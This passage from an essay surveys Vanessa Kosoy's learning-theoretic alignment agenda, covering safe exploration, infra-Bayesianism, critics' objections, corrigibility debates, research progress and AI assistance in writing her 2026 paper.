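Suppose the designer of a warehouse robot knows that the robot can safely drive anywhere on the ground floor. While driving there, the robot learns that a ramp can bear its weight, so it can also use the upper floor. If it can't learn from either floor whether the roof is safe, it never goes there, and the lost opportunity doesn't count as regret in the theorem.

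This keeps part of the advisor idea, because someone who knows the dangers still has to get the agent started. In the delegative protocols, the advisor provides this knowledge one decision at a time, including in situations that nobody planned for. The warehouse robot's designer provides it in advance, in the initial list. Nobody then has to be available while the robot is working, but the robot also has nobody to ask if the list is wrong.

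A rich prior makes new safe actions hard to discover. No matter how many times the robot has crossed the ramp, some hypothesis will predict that the ramp collapses on the next crossing, so the robot can learn only that the ramp is approximately safe. Kosoy suggests that a guarantee might apply whenever the agent's beliefs are close to a simpler set under which it could discover safe actions with certainty. She expects any guarantee of optimality to be intractable if the agent sometimes takes real risks.

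### Is this the right kind of theory?

Even with all three results, the theory would describe agents much more coherent than today's AI systems. One critic of infra-Bayesianism found it easy to imagine that the first AIs capable of ending the world won't be very coherent, and noted that real agents could at best approximate the ideal. Kosoy guesses that understanding the ideal would still give useful insights into systems that approximate it.

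How useful this theory would be depends partly on whether deep learning already does something like what Kosoy is trying to formalise. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she considers it plausible that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, already learn as if they had the kind of prior she is looking for. If so, a theory of that prior could apply to systems that companies are already training. If not, developers would have to adopt a different kind of algorithm, and even with a safety theorem they would have little reason to do so unless the algorithm was also competitive. Kosoy doesn't prioritise deep learning theory, because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough could make AI more capable before anyone knows how to align it. She acknowledges that other parts of her programme may carry the same risk.

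Critics also question whether infra-Bayesianism explains as much as it seems to. To represent a predictor such as the one in Newcomb's problem, the theory originally used the Nirvana trick, which gives the agent infinite reward whenever the prediction is wrong, so that an agent planning for the worst ignores those cases. Critics object that the infinite reward is artificial and that, if both boxes are transparent, the trick only reproduces whatever was assumed about the agent's behavior. Kosoy has said that a newer construction makes the trick unnecessary. David Matolcsi's argument about the monotonicity principle is a more serious challenge because it concerns what such an agent would value, though Kosoy's later version of physicalism removes the principle.

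Kosoy's general case for the programme is a dilemma about any fundamental aspect of intelligent agency that people don't understand. An AI that lacks it is probably not capable enough to protect humanity from unaligned AIs. If an AI has it, the designers don't understand how their AI works, and it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and they are likely to miss it through something they haven't accounted for. She therefore rejects the demand that each mathematical subproblem have its own direct connection to safety. She also thinks a theory helps people who never calculate anything with it, just as an engineer thinks more clearly about engines after learning what heat, work and entropy are.

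The second half of the dilemma is open to challenge because it assumes that ignorance of anything fundamental is unacceptable. Someone who expects to find and correct an AI's errors as they appear would accept much more ignorance, so the disagreement comes back to corrigibility, which Kosoy considers a poor target. The engine analogy supports the value of theory in general, but it doesn't show that this theory has the right concepts.

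Progress since 2023 gives the programme some support. In an overview that year, Kosoy asked for an infra-Bayesian counterpart to a standard measure of how hard a reinforcement learning problem is, and within two years Appel and Kosoy had produced something better. Two outside funders, the UK's AI Security Institute and its Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also supported the first string-prediction paper.

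Time may be the larger problem. In 2023, Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her programme would lead to a solution and had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the programme as a whole. But most of the work was still ahead, and she found it much harder to say whether the solution would "arrive in time". She planned to recruit more researchers. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that adding people to an alignment programme doesn't help much, and she replied that hers had many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel.

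AI is now doing some of this work. Kosoy created the core mathematics of the September 2026 paper with minimal AI assistance and wrote notes containing the algorithms and outlines of the proofs. AI systems, mainly Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then wrote most of the paper outside the introduction, filled in technical details, and found minor errors in her notes and proposed corrections, and she reviewed the result. This kind of help could make it much faster to turn an idea into a finished proof. It is less clear how much it would speed up the search for the right definitions, which matter because even a flawless proof about COSI would be of little use if its definition of "user" identified the wrong person.
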